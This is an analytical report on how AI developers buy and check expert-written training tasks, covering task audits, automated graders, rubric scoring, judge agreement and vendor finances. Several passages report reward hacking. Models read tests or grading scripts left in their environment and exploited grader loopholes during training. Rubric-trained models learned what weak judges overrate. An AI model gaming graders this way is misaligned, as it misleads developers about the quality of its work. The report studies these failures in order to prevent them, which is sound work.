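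A rise in faults could still mean that experienced writers are hurrying, or that the vendor has hired newcomers who make more mistakes even at a comfortable pace. To help distinguish these causes, the vendor should record who wrote and reviewed each task, how long they took and how long they had been doing the job. It could also give randomly chosen writers tighter deadlines and keep the others' deadlines the same. If only the newcomers' tasks had more faults, the vendor could keep growing as long as it trained people early enough, but earlier training wouldn't help if experienced writers also made more mistakes under tight deadlines.

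Vendors could run a rougher version now with tasks they have already sold. Most presumably know when each task arrived and who approved it, so they could send a few hundred from a quiet month and a busy month to the same experts to review. Buyers that order repeatedly from one vendor could do this too. They have less reason than vendors to hide a bad result, though they might not want to share it with competitors.

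## Whether checking can be automated

Good reviewers are scarce, and even three per task miss many faults. If programs and models could take over most of the checking, a vendor could add writers without first training reviewers for months. Checking is easiest to automate when a computer can run the result, as with code, and much harder when someone has to judge it, as with a legal memo.

### Two basic checks for tasks that run

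Reflection required the grader for each coding task to fail the untouched code and pass the reference solution. Neither of these basic checks needs an expert or even a model, so a developer can run both on every task.

In July 2026, Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* published the results of such checks on public collections of programming tasks:

| Collection | Tasks before checking | Tasks kept | Share kept |
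|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench-V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

About half of the 61,541 tasks remained after checking. Most of the 56 tasks removed from R2E-Gym had tests that depended on a network connection or on timing. In Multi-SWE, some tests passed before anyone had changed the code, so a model would have received full marks without doing any work. Other tasks failed because the saved copy of the computer they run on had stopped working, or because a program's output no longer matched the expected output.

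The figure for SWE-rebench-V2 probably overstates the share of bad tasks. Prime Intellect dropped all tasks in some programming languages because their saved environments were broken, so some of the 25,804 missing tasks may be sound but impossible to run. These faults mostly come from poor software maintenance, and engineers can fix them without help from subject experts such as doctors or lawyers.

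Each check needs to be run more than once because some tests fail only occasionally. A grader that wrongly fails the reference solution one time in ten has an 81% chance of going undetected in two runs, and a 59% chance in the five runs that Reflection required for its command-line tasks. Prime Intellect reran failures up to ten times to identify tests that always failed, and made second passes to catch unreliable ones.

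### What the two checks miss

The two checks run the grader on only one bad attempt and one good one, but training will produce thousands of others. The checks can't catch the overly strict tests that often come with old code changes, because the original solution always has the details those tests require. Every SWE-bench task passes both checks by design, including the faulty ones that OpenAI found.

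Running more correct solutions through the tests would help expose these faults. If a task's tests reject 30% of correct solutions, one new correct solution has a 30% chance of revealing the problem, and five independent ones have an 83% chance. Models can produce many attempts, but someone still has to decide which rejected attempts were correct.

The checks also don't look for ways to cheat. A model often works on the same computer where its work is later graded, and may find the tests or the expected answers there. R2E-Gym left its tests in a readable folder, and Multi-SWE did the same with its grading scripts. Prime Intellect now hides such files until the attempt is over, but calls this "mitigation, not a guarantee". It has seen models exploit the remaining loopholes in its own training runs, and plans to grade on a separate computer. That should stop a model from tampering with the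 grader, but bad work will still pass tests that check too little.

### Models as reviewers of coding tasks

Finding tests that are too strict or too loose takes some judgement, and models can now supply part of it. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI used an automated filter that read the instructions, the tests and several models' attempts at each task. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks. They could also run the code and read the rest of the program, which often makes clear what a vague instruction meant.

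The filter raised few false alarms. No flagged task had "not broken" as the engineers' most common verdict. The filter also meant that the engineers didn't have to review the other 445 tasks, or 61% of the collection, but without those reviews the audit can't show how many broken tasks the filter missed.

Having a model read code is a poor substitute for running it. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, turned programming tasks into conversations with a simulated user. They kept a conversation if a strong model usually solved the task and a weak one usually failed, using tests to decide which answers were right. Training on these conversations raised a small Qwen model's average on three coding benchmarks from 21.0 to 34.0.

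When a model judge compared the answers with the known solution instead, the average was only 25.0. On ordinary contest problems, the trained model scored 28.0, down from 36.8 before training. The researchers think the judge accepted invalid problems that running the code would have caught.

Models that read code may be more useful alongside tests. *SWE-RM* (2025) describes a model that scores a coding attempt without running it. When it picked the best of several attempts by a large Qwen coding model, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 67.0% to 74.6%. But two scoring models that picked attempts about equally well produced different results as graders in training. Developers therefore can't choose a grader for training only by how well it picks the best attempt.

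### Graders for desktop software

Tasks that involve clicking through ordinary programs don't come with tests, so each needs its own grader. In *SCALECUA*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) used models to write and check these graders. One model proposes a task and writes a short program that inspects the final state of the computer, such as the fonts in a saved presentation. A second checks the instruction and the grader for ambiguity and faulty logic. A third attempts the task on a live desktop to see whether the goal is reachable and the grader responds correctly.

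This produced about 24,000 tasks, and nearly 3,000 passed every filter. The researchers put the cost at about $1 per accepted task. Even if the $1 is the cost of each of the 24,000 tasks, those that passed every filter cost about $8 each, a small fraction of a vendor's usual price.

The model reviewer mattered a great deal. Without it, the share of graders that ran properly fell from 94.5% to 62.3%. But a grader can run properly and still give the wrong score, so the researchers asked experts to judge 160 attempts:

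| Programs | Attempts | Agreement with experts | Failed attempts accepted | Successful attempts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday desktop programs | 100 | 78.0% | 9 of 18 | 13 of 82 |
| Scientific programs | 60 | 90.0% | 2 of 25 | 4 of 35 |
| All | 160 | 82.5% | 11 of 43 | 17 of 117 |

The graders agreed with the experts on 82.5% of attempts overall, but a grader that accepted everything would have agreed on 73%, the share the experts judged successful. The graders accepted about 26% of failed attempts and rejected about 15% of successful ones. By the earlier formula for random errors, good work would therefore earn an average reward 0.60 higher than bad work. For everyday programs the difference is only 0.34, although that estimate is based on just 18 failed attempts, and the true share of failed attempts accepted could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

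Training on the tasks still raised a Qwen model's score on OSWorld, a test of desktop skills, from 43.9% to 64.6%. The score reached 68.7% once the researchers added tasks based on the model's own attempts. They split tasks it had failed into easier steps, starting where it first went wrong, and joined tasks it had solved into harder ones. The last 4.1 points came from better-chosen tasks, so they don't show that the graders were accurate. But the overall gain fits the theory that a model can learn from an unreliable grader as long as good work scores higher on average.

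### Testing a grader from both sides

Lv and colleagues threw out about seven tasks in eight. Tencent's Hy Frontier Team (2026), in *UI-Mate*, repairs faulty tasks where it can. Its graders must also pass the two basic checks, which the team writes as:

$$R(\mathcal{E}_0) = 0, \qquad R(\mathcal{E}^*) = 1$$

Here *R* is the grader, 𝓔₀ is the computer at the start of the task and 𝓔* is the computer after the reference solution. To stop the grader from copying the reference solution, one agent builds the environment and the solution, and another writes the grader from the task's specification. The team points out that both agents can still misunderstand the task in the same way, in which case the checks pass even though the grader is wrong.

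So it tries the grader on two more results. Suppose the task is to make every heading in a presentation blue. One agent slightly spoils a correct presentation, perhaps by turning one heading back to black. If the grader accepts this, it is too loose. Another agent reaches the goal in a different way, perhaps by changing the template instead of each slide, and a grader that rejects this result is too strict. Real attempts by a model can reveal further problems, such as a program that stores the same result in an unexpected form.

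Agents can then repair the grader, the starting files, the reference solution or an unclear instruction. The task has to pass all the checks again after each repair, and the team undoes changes that fix one fault but cause another. The team trains only on tasks whose graders have accepted good work and rejected plausible bad work.

This targets both kinds of error in the SCALECUA audit, but it is unclear how many errors it removes. The resulting model scored 77.0% on a corrected version of OSWorld. It had also learned by imitation, partly from recordings of people at work, so that score doesn't isolate the effect of better graders. A more direct test would have experts judge a sample of attempts before and after the repairs. Models also produce the extra results, so one that misreads the instruction may build a misleading test from it.

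### How a rubric becomes a score

A legal memo has no final state for a program to inspect. A model judge instead decides whether each criterion in a rubric holds, and a formula combines the answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this one:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The weight of criterion *k* is *w*ₖ, and *g*ₖ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Criteria with negative weights describe mistakes, so an answer earns those points by avoiding the mistakes.

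Suppose a lawyer writes five criteria for a memo about a shipping company's liability:

| Criterion | Weight | Short memo | Long memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the clause that limits liability | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains why the clause may not cover negligence | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the deadline for a claim | 3 | No | Yes |
| Mentions the company's insurance | 2 | No | Yes |
| Cites a case that doesn't exist | −4 | No | Yes |

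The weights add up to 20 when we ignore the minus sign. The short memo gets 6 + 5 + 4 = 15 points, or 0.75. The long one gets 6 + 5 + 3 + 2 = 16, or 0.80, so it scores higher despite the invented case. If these were the only two attempts in a group, GRPO would give the long memo an advantage of +1 and the short one −1, because dividing by the standard deviation scales up even a small difference.

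The lawyer could penalize the invented case more heavily or make it disqualifying. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a coding test with criteria based on what maintainers of open-source projects would accept, gives zero to any solution that fails a "blocking" criterion. This makes the judge's mistakes affect scores more. If a judge wrongly fails 3% of good answers on each of five blocking criteria, and the mistakes are independent, about 14% of perfect answers get zero.

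Experts may also disagree about the criteria themselves. Two lawyers will usually agree on whether a memo gives a deadline, but may disagree about whether its explanation is adequate.

### How often model judges agree with experts

Raw agreement can mislead when most answers are good, as it did for the desktop graders. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

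$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the SCALECUA audit, observed agreement was 82.5% and chance agreement was about 59%, so kappa was about 0.57.

Model judges can agree with experts on professional work about as closely as experts agree with each other. For *PRBench* (2025), a collection of expert rubrics for high-stakes professional questions, two experts and several models graded responses to the same 101 tasks. GPT-4.1 and the cheaper o4-mini both had a kappa of about 0.60 with the experts, compared with 0.59 between the experts. Claude Haiku 4.5 was somewhat worse, at 0.54.

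So a model can replace the second expert here without much loss, but the second expert wasn't very reliable either. If half the criteria are met, a kappa of 0.59 means two experts disagree about one criterion in five. A better model can't fix that, because the experts haven't agreed on a verdict for it to match.

Other studies found larger gaps between models and people. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which covers long research reports, the best model judge agreed with people at least 12 points less, on a 100-point measure, than people agreed with each other at best. Agreement between models and people was about 20 points higher when verdicts were yes-or-no than when they allowed partial credit. This supports the common practice of splitting a criterion into smaller questions instead of giving partial credit.

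Overall quality is even harder to judge automatically. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), models and experts chose the better answer in each pair. GPT-5 agreed with the majority of three experts 75.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were 0.44 and 0.27. The models were also stricter than the experts on individual criteria, and often gave no credit for partly met criteria that the experts accepted.

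The same models can judge well on one criterion and badly on another. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five models with three people on questions about culture. When rating how well an answer did its task, the models agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with one another. On two more subjective rubrics, the figures were 58% and 66%.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that rewording rubrics to make them clearer led models to agree more with each other but not with people. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that a criterion means what its author intended, and a vendor who rewords a rubric without experts until several models give the same verdicts may not have improved it. Disagreement among models may still help identify bad criteria. CalibratedRubric, a method the same study describes, discards criteria on which models disagree, and this brought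 the scores closer to people's.

### What happens when a model trains on a rubric

A judge that is accurate on ordinary answers may become less accurate during training, because the model learns what the judge overrates. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score *J* as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

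The first term is the real quality of the answer, *B* is the judge's bias, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, and ε is random noise. Training can raise *B* without improving the answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI ran the medical experiment described earlier, in which a weak judge wrongly gave more and more credit as training went on. They measured its errors against the majority verdict of three leading models. Before training, GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, matched that verdict on 83% of medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B matched it on 92%. Despite this seemingly modest difference, the weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B during training.

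The researchers sorted 53,447 of these errors into three types. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several requirements and the judge gave credit when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related point or the right general topic. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges and stayed the same throughout training. Writing one requirement per criterion can prevent some errors of the first type.

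They also found a way to detect the problem without a stronger judge. They gave the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would be to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. This likelihood should rise as the model learns what the rubric asks for. When the model was trained with the weak judge, the likelihood stopped rising partway through, at about the time scores from the three leading models peaked, while scores from the weak judge kept climbing. A developer could use this measure to decide when to stop training.

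A stronger judge did not solve every problem. With the rubric, the leading models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts, but without it they mostly chose the untrained model's. On a seven-point scale, training made answers 1.07 points more complete, but 2.91 points less concise and 0.85 points less accurate.

The likely cause is that the criteria did little to check for errors. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% went to checking that claims were true or that something was absent. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. But these rubrics came from an automated collection. In HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by doctors, 22.5% of the weight went to checking for truth or absence, so experts seem to be better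 at including such checks, though their rubrics are lopsided too.

Developers can make a rubric harder to exploit without rewriting it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the criteria at each training step and scores all attempts at a prompt on the rest, so the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. Removing 30–50% of them worked best, and a stronger judge gave the resulting model better marks on unfamiliar tests. But removing criteria can't supply one that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts, much as Tencent's team does with its graders.

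### Learning a reward from published writing

Developers can also use a reward model instead of rubrics. Yin and colleagues trained one model with a reward model and another with an answer checker, using the same mathematics problems. The reward model never saw the correct answers, yet the model trained with it scored 78.8 on MATH500, against 79.8 for the one trained with the checker. But a reward model can only reflect the preferences of the people whose choices it learned from. Li and colleagues, most of them at Meta, argue that non-experts can't teach it to recognise expert work.

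Researchers proposed reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics (RL-XAR) in October 2026. The method uses good writing that experts have already published. The researchers removed a section from a computer-science paper and asked a model to write a replacement of about the same length. A good judge should usually prefer the original, but leading models preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of direct comparisons. When the models used rubrics that GPT-5.6 had helped to generate, they always preferred the replacement.

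The problem was the rubrics, which listed everything in the paper that the section might mention. Models scored well by fitting the whole paper into each section, while the human authors lost points for material they had deliberately left out.

RL-XAR learns better rubrics in a loop. A model follows a general set of instructions to write a rubric for each missing section. A judge scores the original section and a machine-written version, and another model revises the instructions to widen the gap in the original's favour. With only 52 sections from 13 papers, the original went from scoring 4.2 points below the machine's version to 2.76 points above it on held-out papers. The new rubrics rewarded selectivity and staying within the section's purpose. The researchers then trained a Qwen model on the learned rubrics and repeated the process to find its remaining weaknesses.

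In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model's sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2, and its story continuations by 19 to 1. These margins are too large to be chance, but the judges had designed the method themselves. They did at least compare sections of their own papers, on which they are experts.

The rubric scores are harder to interpret, since the optimiser chose rubrics that favour human writing. They might reward some superficial sign of it. The gap between human and machine writing was 1.39 for high-quality papers and only 0.37 for poor ones, which counts against this. On the other hand, training on the first set of rubrics lowered the model's score on the second set from 10.4 to 7.0, on a scale where the human original gets 10. It took another round of training to reverse the drop.

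The method also needs a capable judge. For Wikipedia articles, training raised the Qwen model's score only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9 without this training. The researchers blame this partly on the judge they used in training, which couldn't grade such articles well enough. Even with a good judge, training introduced stylistic quirks. In stories, the model's average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the originals. Adding a simple program that measures features like sentence length brought the average down to 20 without lowering the rubric score.

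The method is attractive for expert data because nobody has to write rubrics or grade attempts. But it needs examples that are clearly better than a model's work, along with the material the author worked from. Papers and novels meet both conditions. A bank's merger models and a law firm's advice mostly stay private, so a vendor would have to pay for them. The vendor might not need many. If 50 excellent examples were enough, as they roughly were for the paper sections, bankers could produce them in about 250 hours at Handshake's average of five hours per task.

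## Whether the limits are easing

A vendor that wants to sell more expert tasks has to find experts, manage them and check their work. It also has to grade work that has no single right answer, and learn how particular workplaces operate. Some of this has become easier since 2025, mostly where software can do the job:

| Limit | What has changed since 2025 | Has it eased? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding experts | Vendors have bigger networks, but rare specialists cost more | Yes for common professions, probably not for rare ones |
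| Managing experts | Vendors use models heavily, but large projects still end abruptly | Little sign of it |
| Checking tasks | Programs and models find many faults in tasks that a computer can run | Yes for software, much less elsewhere |
| Grading open-ended work | Researchers have new ways to write rubrics, but checkable work is pulling ahead | Slightly |
| Reaching private workplace knowledge | Developers can buy imitation workplaces, recordings and company records | Partly |

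### Finding experts

Mercor has grown so fast that recruiting can't have held it back much. Its valuation doubled from $10 billion in October 2025 to $20 billion in November 2026, when it raised $750 million. Foody (2026) wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor's network had more than five million experts "getting paid to train frontier AI models".

Mercor's accounts suggest that most of them do very little of this work. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (roughly "The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic"; 茄子, 2026) summarises in Chinese a financial document that The Information obtained in July. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and paid about two thirds of it, roughly $409 million, to contractors. Split evenly among five million people, that would be $82 each for six months, or less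 than two hours' pay at the $45 an hour that Katya saw advertised. At that rate, $409 million pays for about nine million hours, the work of roughly 9,000 people employed full-time for those six months.

So the five million are better understood as people Mercor can call on than as its workforce. A list that long still helps when a customer suddenly needs 50 tax lawyers. But neither the list nor the valuation is evidence that the tasks are good. Scale AI also recruited quickly for Bulba, and its staff complained of large amounts of spam.

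Specialists are getting more expensive. Labelbox, which supplies experts to OpenAI and others, said in 2025 that about 20% of its contractors earned over $90 an hour and nearly 10% earned over $120, according to ForkLog's October article *Office AI*. Rates for top experts were expected to reach $150 to $250 within 18 months. Developers had started with people who had a student's knowledge of a subject, but by then they were recruiting from organisations such as NASA.

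Higher pay reduces how much checking a fixed price can cover. A vendor that spends $1,000 on an expert's time gets about 11 hours at $90 an hour but only five at $200. Handshake's bankers needed five hours on average to do one of their own tasks, so the higher rate would leave no time for writing the rubric or for a blind solve.

Part of the rise may be because the work is harder. If vendors now want a NASA engineer where they once wanted a student, pay would rise even if students were no harder to find.

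### Managing experts

In early 2026, a founder told Barber and Denain that experts were easier to find than to manage, and there is little evidence that this has changed. Customers' buying habits are part of the problem. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter, and a researcher at one of the newer developers had seen some worth $300,000 to $500,000, which would buy 300 to 500 tasks at $1,000 each. If reviewers need two months of training, as they do at Meta, a vendor that starts training them when a three-month order arrives will have their help for only the last month.

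Orders can also stop without warning, as they did in November 2025 for the contractors on Musen, Mercor's project for Meta. In March 2026 hackers attacked Mercor through one of its suppliers, and Meta suspended its work with the company. The work hadn't resumed by July, when Dina (2026) wrote in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor had lost Meta as a customer because of the breach.

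The contractors' accounts of work running out show how unstable the work is, but not that demand fell across the industry, since Mercor's revenue kept rising throughout. About 91% of that revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that develop AI models, and when one of them changes its plans, thousands of trained people may have no work.

Models might take over some of the managing. Foody wrote that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries, and that this spending "pays for itself". He didn't say how much of it goes to interviewing applicants, supervising contractors or checking tasks. The comparison also leaves out contractors' pay, which is Mercor's largest cost.

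Some of the bill may come from running models to test whether tasks are hard enough, rather than from management. At the $7.50 per attempt implied by Mechanize's figures, Mercor's usual check of ten attempts per task would cost $75, or $7.5 million for 100,000 tasks.

Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Better organisation could explain this, but so could higher prices or pay cuts like the one Musen's contractors faced. The company expects a margin of 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, so it evidently plans to spend a much smaller share of its revenue on experts.

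More hopefully, supervisors don't need rare training. Barber and Denain heard that subject knowledge and prompting skill matter more for creating tasks than a background in machine learning. One researcher thought a very heavy user of coding agents might understand the limits of current models better than an AI researcher. As more lawyers and accountants use these models every day, more of them should be able to spot a task that is too easy or a rubric that a model could exploit.

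### Checking tasks

Checking has improved most for tasks that a computer can run. Prime Intellect discarded about half of a pool of public programming tasks, mostly by running their tests, and Tencent's agents now test graders on deliberately broken and alternative solutions before training begins. Neither method requires waiting for experts to become available.

The remaining faults take longer to find. Barber and Denain's interviewees most often named resistance to reward hacking as the mark of a good task, and one founder said achieving it takes "many many iterations". For example, a model that has to fix a bug might look through the project's saved history and copy the programmers' later repair. Someone has to anticipate this, or see it happen, before anyone can remove the later history.

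The interviewees also thought that models had become less likely to cheat over the previous year. This helps, but it makes a faulty grader harder to notice, because fewer attempts exploit the fault while the vendor tests the task. A developer that then trains on the task for hundreds of steps may still reward the rare attempt that exploits the fault.

In professional work, a program can confirm that a spreadsheet opens and its formulas run, but not that a takeover model uses a sensible tax rate. The best-documented check on such work is still to have another expert do the task, which takes as long as it did in 2025. According to 茄子, Mercor maintains that human experts remain irreplaceable in complicated, high-stakes fields such as law. Mercor has an interest in saying so because it earns its money from those experts, but the moderate agreement between model judges and professionals also supports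 the claim.

### Grading open-ended work

In their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the researchers Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They nonetheless call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly.

The way developers buy tasks probably widens this gap. One founder told Barber and Denain that AI developers "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and so expected enormous growth in office tasks such as updating customer records. Many of these tasks end in a definite state, such as an expense report filed under the right account. Tasks that involve advising a client are less attractive to developers because they have no such end state, even if the client would pay more for the advice.

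Even programming is partly open-ended. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass the same tests, while some reflect better engineering decisions. If developers reward only passing the tests, a model's success rate can rise for years without its designs improving much.

Models can still be improving at open-ended work while the gap widens. Within a year, for example, they got better at designing evaluations for METR. The gap is also hard to measure, because a fair test of open-ended work needs the same reliable graders that training lacks. Benchmark makers, like buyers of training tasks, find it easier to cover work with clear answers.

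Researchers have some new methods, such as RL-XAR, which learns its rubrics from published writing. But it has so far succeeded in fields where plenty of good writing is public.

Better graders may not be enough either. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and an investor in Prime Intellect, wrote in 2025 that he was optimistic about environments but "bearish on reinforcement learning specifically" (quoted in Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents*, 2025). If he is right, a model would learn less than it should from even a perfectly accurate score for a legal memo.

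### Reaching private workplace knowledge

Foody argues that professional work depends on two kinds of knowledge that models lack: how people do a task in general, and how a particular company does it under its own systems, policies and standards. Vendors have made more progress on the general knowledge than on the company-specific knowledge.

Much of that progress has come from imitations of workplace software. By 2025 the vendor Turing had built more than 1,000 environments, including copies of Airbnb and Zendesk, a customer-support program. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that Foody had himself backed and whose staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. Palazzolo reported in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that Fleet, which also makes such copies, reached a valuation of $750 million within about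 two years of its founding.

Some startups now simulate whole companies. Bespoke Labs builds simulations that include large codebases, system logs, support tickets, emails and Slack conversations (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). A model can practise looking for a decision buried in an email thread, which it can't do in a copy of a single program. But someone still has to invent the emails, and an invented company tends to lack the exceptions that employees learn about only after a customer complains.

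Partnerships with software companies give developers better information about how a product works. OpenAI has added health services to its earlier partnerships with Shopify and Stripe. But not every company wants to help. Barber and Denain note that Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and has blocked most AI agents from its site. Even a willing partner knows its own software better than it knows its customers' work. The makers of a payroll program, for example, can't explain why one factory pays its night shift differently.

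Companies can get that kind of detail from how people use their products. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and trains its own models, can turn what its users do into training tasks. The requests are real, and a programmer's later edits are a clue to what was wrong with the model's answer. This works best in programming, where people already work inside the tool and tests are common. A company whose product handles medical notes or merger plans would find it harder to get its customers' permission to train on their data.

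Developers can also record people at work. In September 2025, Drew's *Researchers Record Their Work So AI Can Do Their Jobs* described AI researchers who were recording their own work. They are unusually easy to recruit because they work for the companies that want the recordings. According to ForkLog, one senior OpenAI executive had said privately that he expected "the entire economy" to become an "RL machine". ForkLog took this to mean that models would learn from recordings of doctors, lawyers and logistics staff.

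Others buy existing records. Data startups reportedly paid heating and air-conditioning companies $150,000 for theirs, which would buy 75 to 750 finished tasks at the usual prices. Mercor now also offers businesses "data monetization" on its website.

However, purchased records, such as invoices, still have to be turned into tasks. They show what employees did, including their mistakes, but usually not whether the result was any good. Someone who understands the business has to pick a piece of work, reconstruct what the employee knew at the time and write a grader. Buying records removes the need to invent realistic material, but these experts, who are the hardest people to find, still have much of the same work to do.

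Foody hopes that companies will pay for this themselves. Mercor helps them write tests based on their own workflows and train an open model, which anybody can download and modify, to meet their standards. He says that what Mercor learns from companies improves its work for AI developers, and vice versa. But a bank that pays to train its own model has little reason to let competitors benefit, so much of the detailed knowledge may never reach the developers of general-purpose models.

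Public benchmarks also still don't cover most kinds of work. In Mercor's map of the American economy, six of the 22 groups of occupations have no occupation with meaningful benchmark coverage. In education, nine of 62 occupations are covered.

### What developers spend on data

If expert tasks were becoming plentiful, developers might be able to spend less on them. A forecast attributed to OpenAI seems to point that way, but it is older than it looks, and later reports point in the opposite direction:

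| Date of original report | Developer | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $500 million a year, falling to $200 million towards 2030 | Training data in general |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Over $1 billion in the following year, under discussion | Environments |
| By October 2025 | OpenAI | About $1 billion in 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030 | Experts and environments |

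The $500 million was probably the cost for 2024. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* presents the falling forecast as new and gives the $500 million as the cost for "this year". But its other figures, including a total loss of $44 billion up to 2028 and a cash burn of $340 million in the first half of 2024, match those in The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show*. Both articles draw on Weinberg's (2024) *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026*, published in The Information on 9 October 2024.

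OpenAI had released o1, the model that started the current wave of reinforcement learning, only a month before. Its "data costs" may also have included payments to publishers, since it was signing many media deals. The forecast is therefore weak evidence about the market for expert tasks, which hardly existed then in its present form.

In the 2024 documents, OpenAI expected to spend $10 billion on training models in 2026. By 2025 it had raised that figure to $19 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. A data forecast from the same 2024 documents is probably outdated too.

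The two 2025 figures are more relevant. Both seem to come from an article in The Information about how Anthropic and OpenAI were training "AI co-workers" to use office software. Barber and Denain report Anthropic's figure from the article as over $1 billion, while ForkLog reports it as up to $1 billion. Anthropic had only discussed spending this amount, so it may have spent more or less. OpenAI's figure would have to grow by about 52% a year to rise from $1 billion to $8 billion in five years.

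Mercor's revenue, which was running at $2 billion a year in June 2026, is a useful check on these plans. If developers still accounted for 91% of it, they were paying Mercor about $1.8 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 figures combined. The comparison is imperfect because Mercor also sells to Google DeepMind and several newer developers, and one busy month can exaggerate a yearly rate. Even so, Mercor's revenue would be hard to explain if developers' total spending on experts and environments had fallen since 2025.

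These are still modest sums for the largest developers. OpenAI expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025, so $1 billion for experts and environments would have been about a ninth as much. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Half of a $1 billion annual budget would be under 6% of that, though that figure probably includes the cost of serving customers. Both companies could afford many more tasks if they thought the tasks were good enough, which fits the founder's complaint that quality was the only limit on revenue.

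Budgets may eventually fall for at least three reasons: good tasks might become cheaper to make, developers might move the work in-house, or additional tasks might no longer improve their models much. Only the first would mean that the limits had eased.

In-house work is especially easy to miss because a developer's own data team is paid out of personnel costs. In the 2024 documents, OpenAI's personnel costs rise from $700 million to $2 billion in a single year. That increase is more than four times the predicted $300 million fall in data costs, so it could have included the pay of a large data team. Machine-made tasks are also easy to miss, since developers pay for them mainly through computing costs. Barber and Denain found xAI and Anthropic advertising for people to build environments, but neither advertisements nor budgets show how many tasks these teams produce.

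Mercor expects less than a third of its revenue to come from model developers by 2030. Developers could spend as much as they do now and still account for only a third if Mercor's total revenue grew to about 2.8 times its current level. Mercor told investors it expected to be earning at a rate of $2.8 billion a year by the end of 2026, up from $2 billion in June, so it was still planning for rapid growth while developers were its main customers. It also plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.
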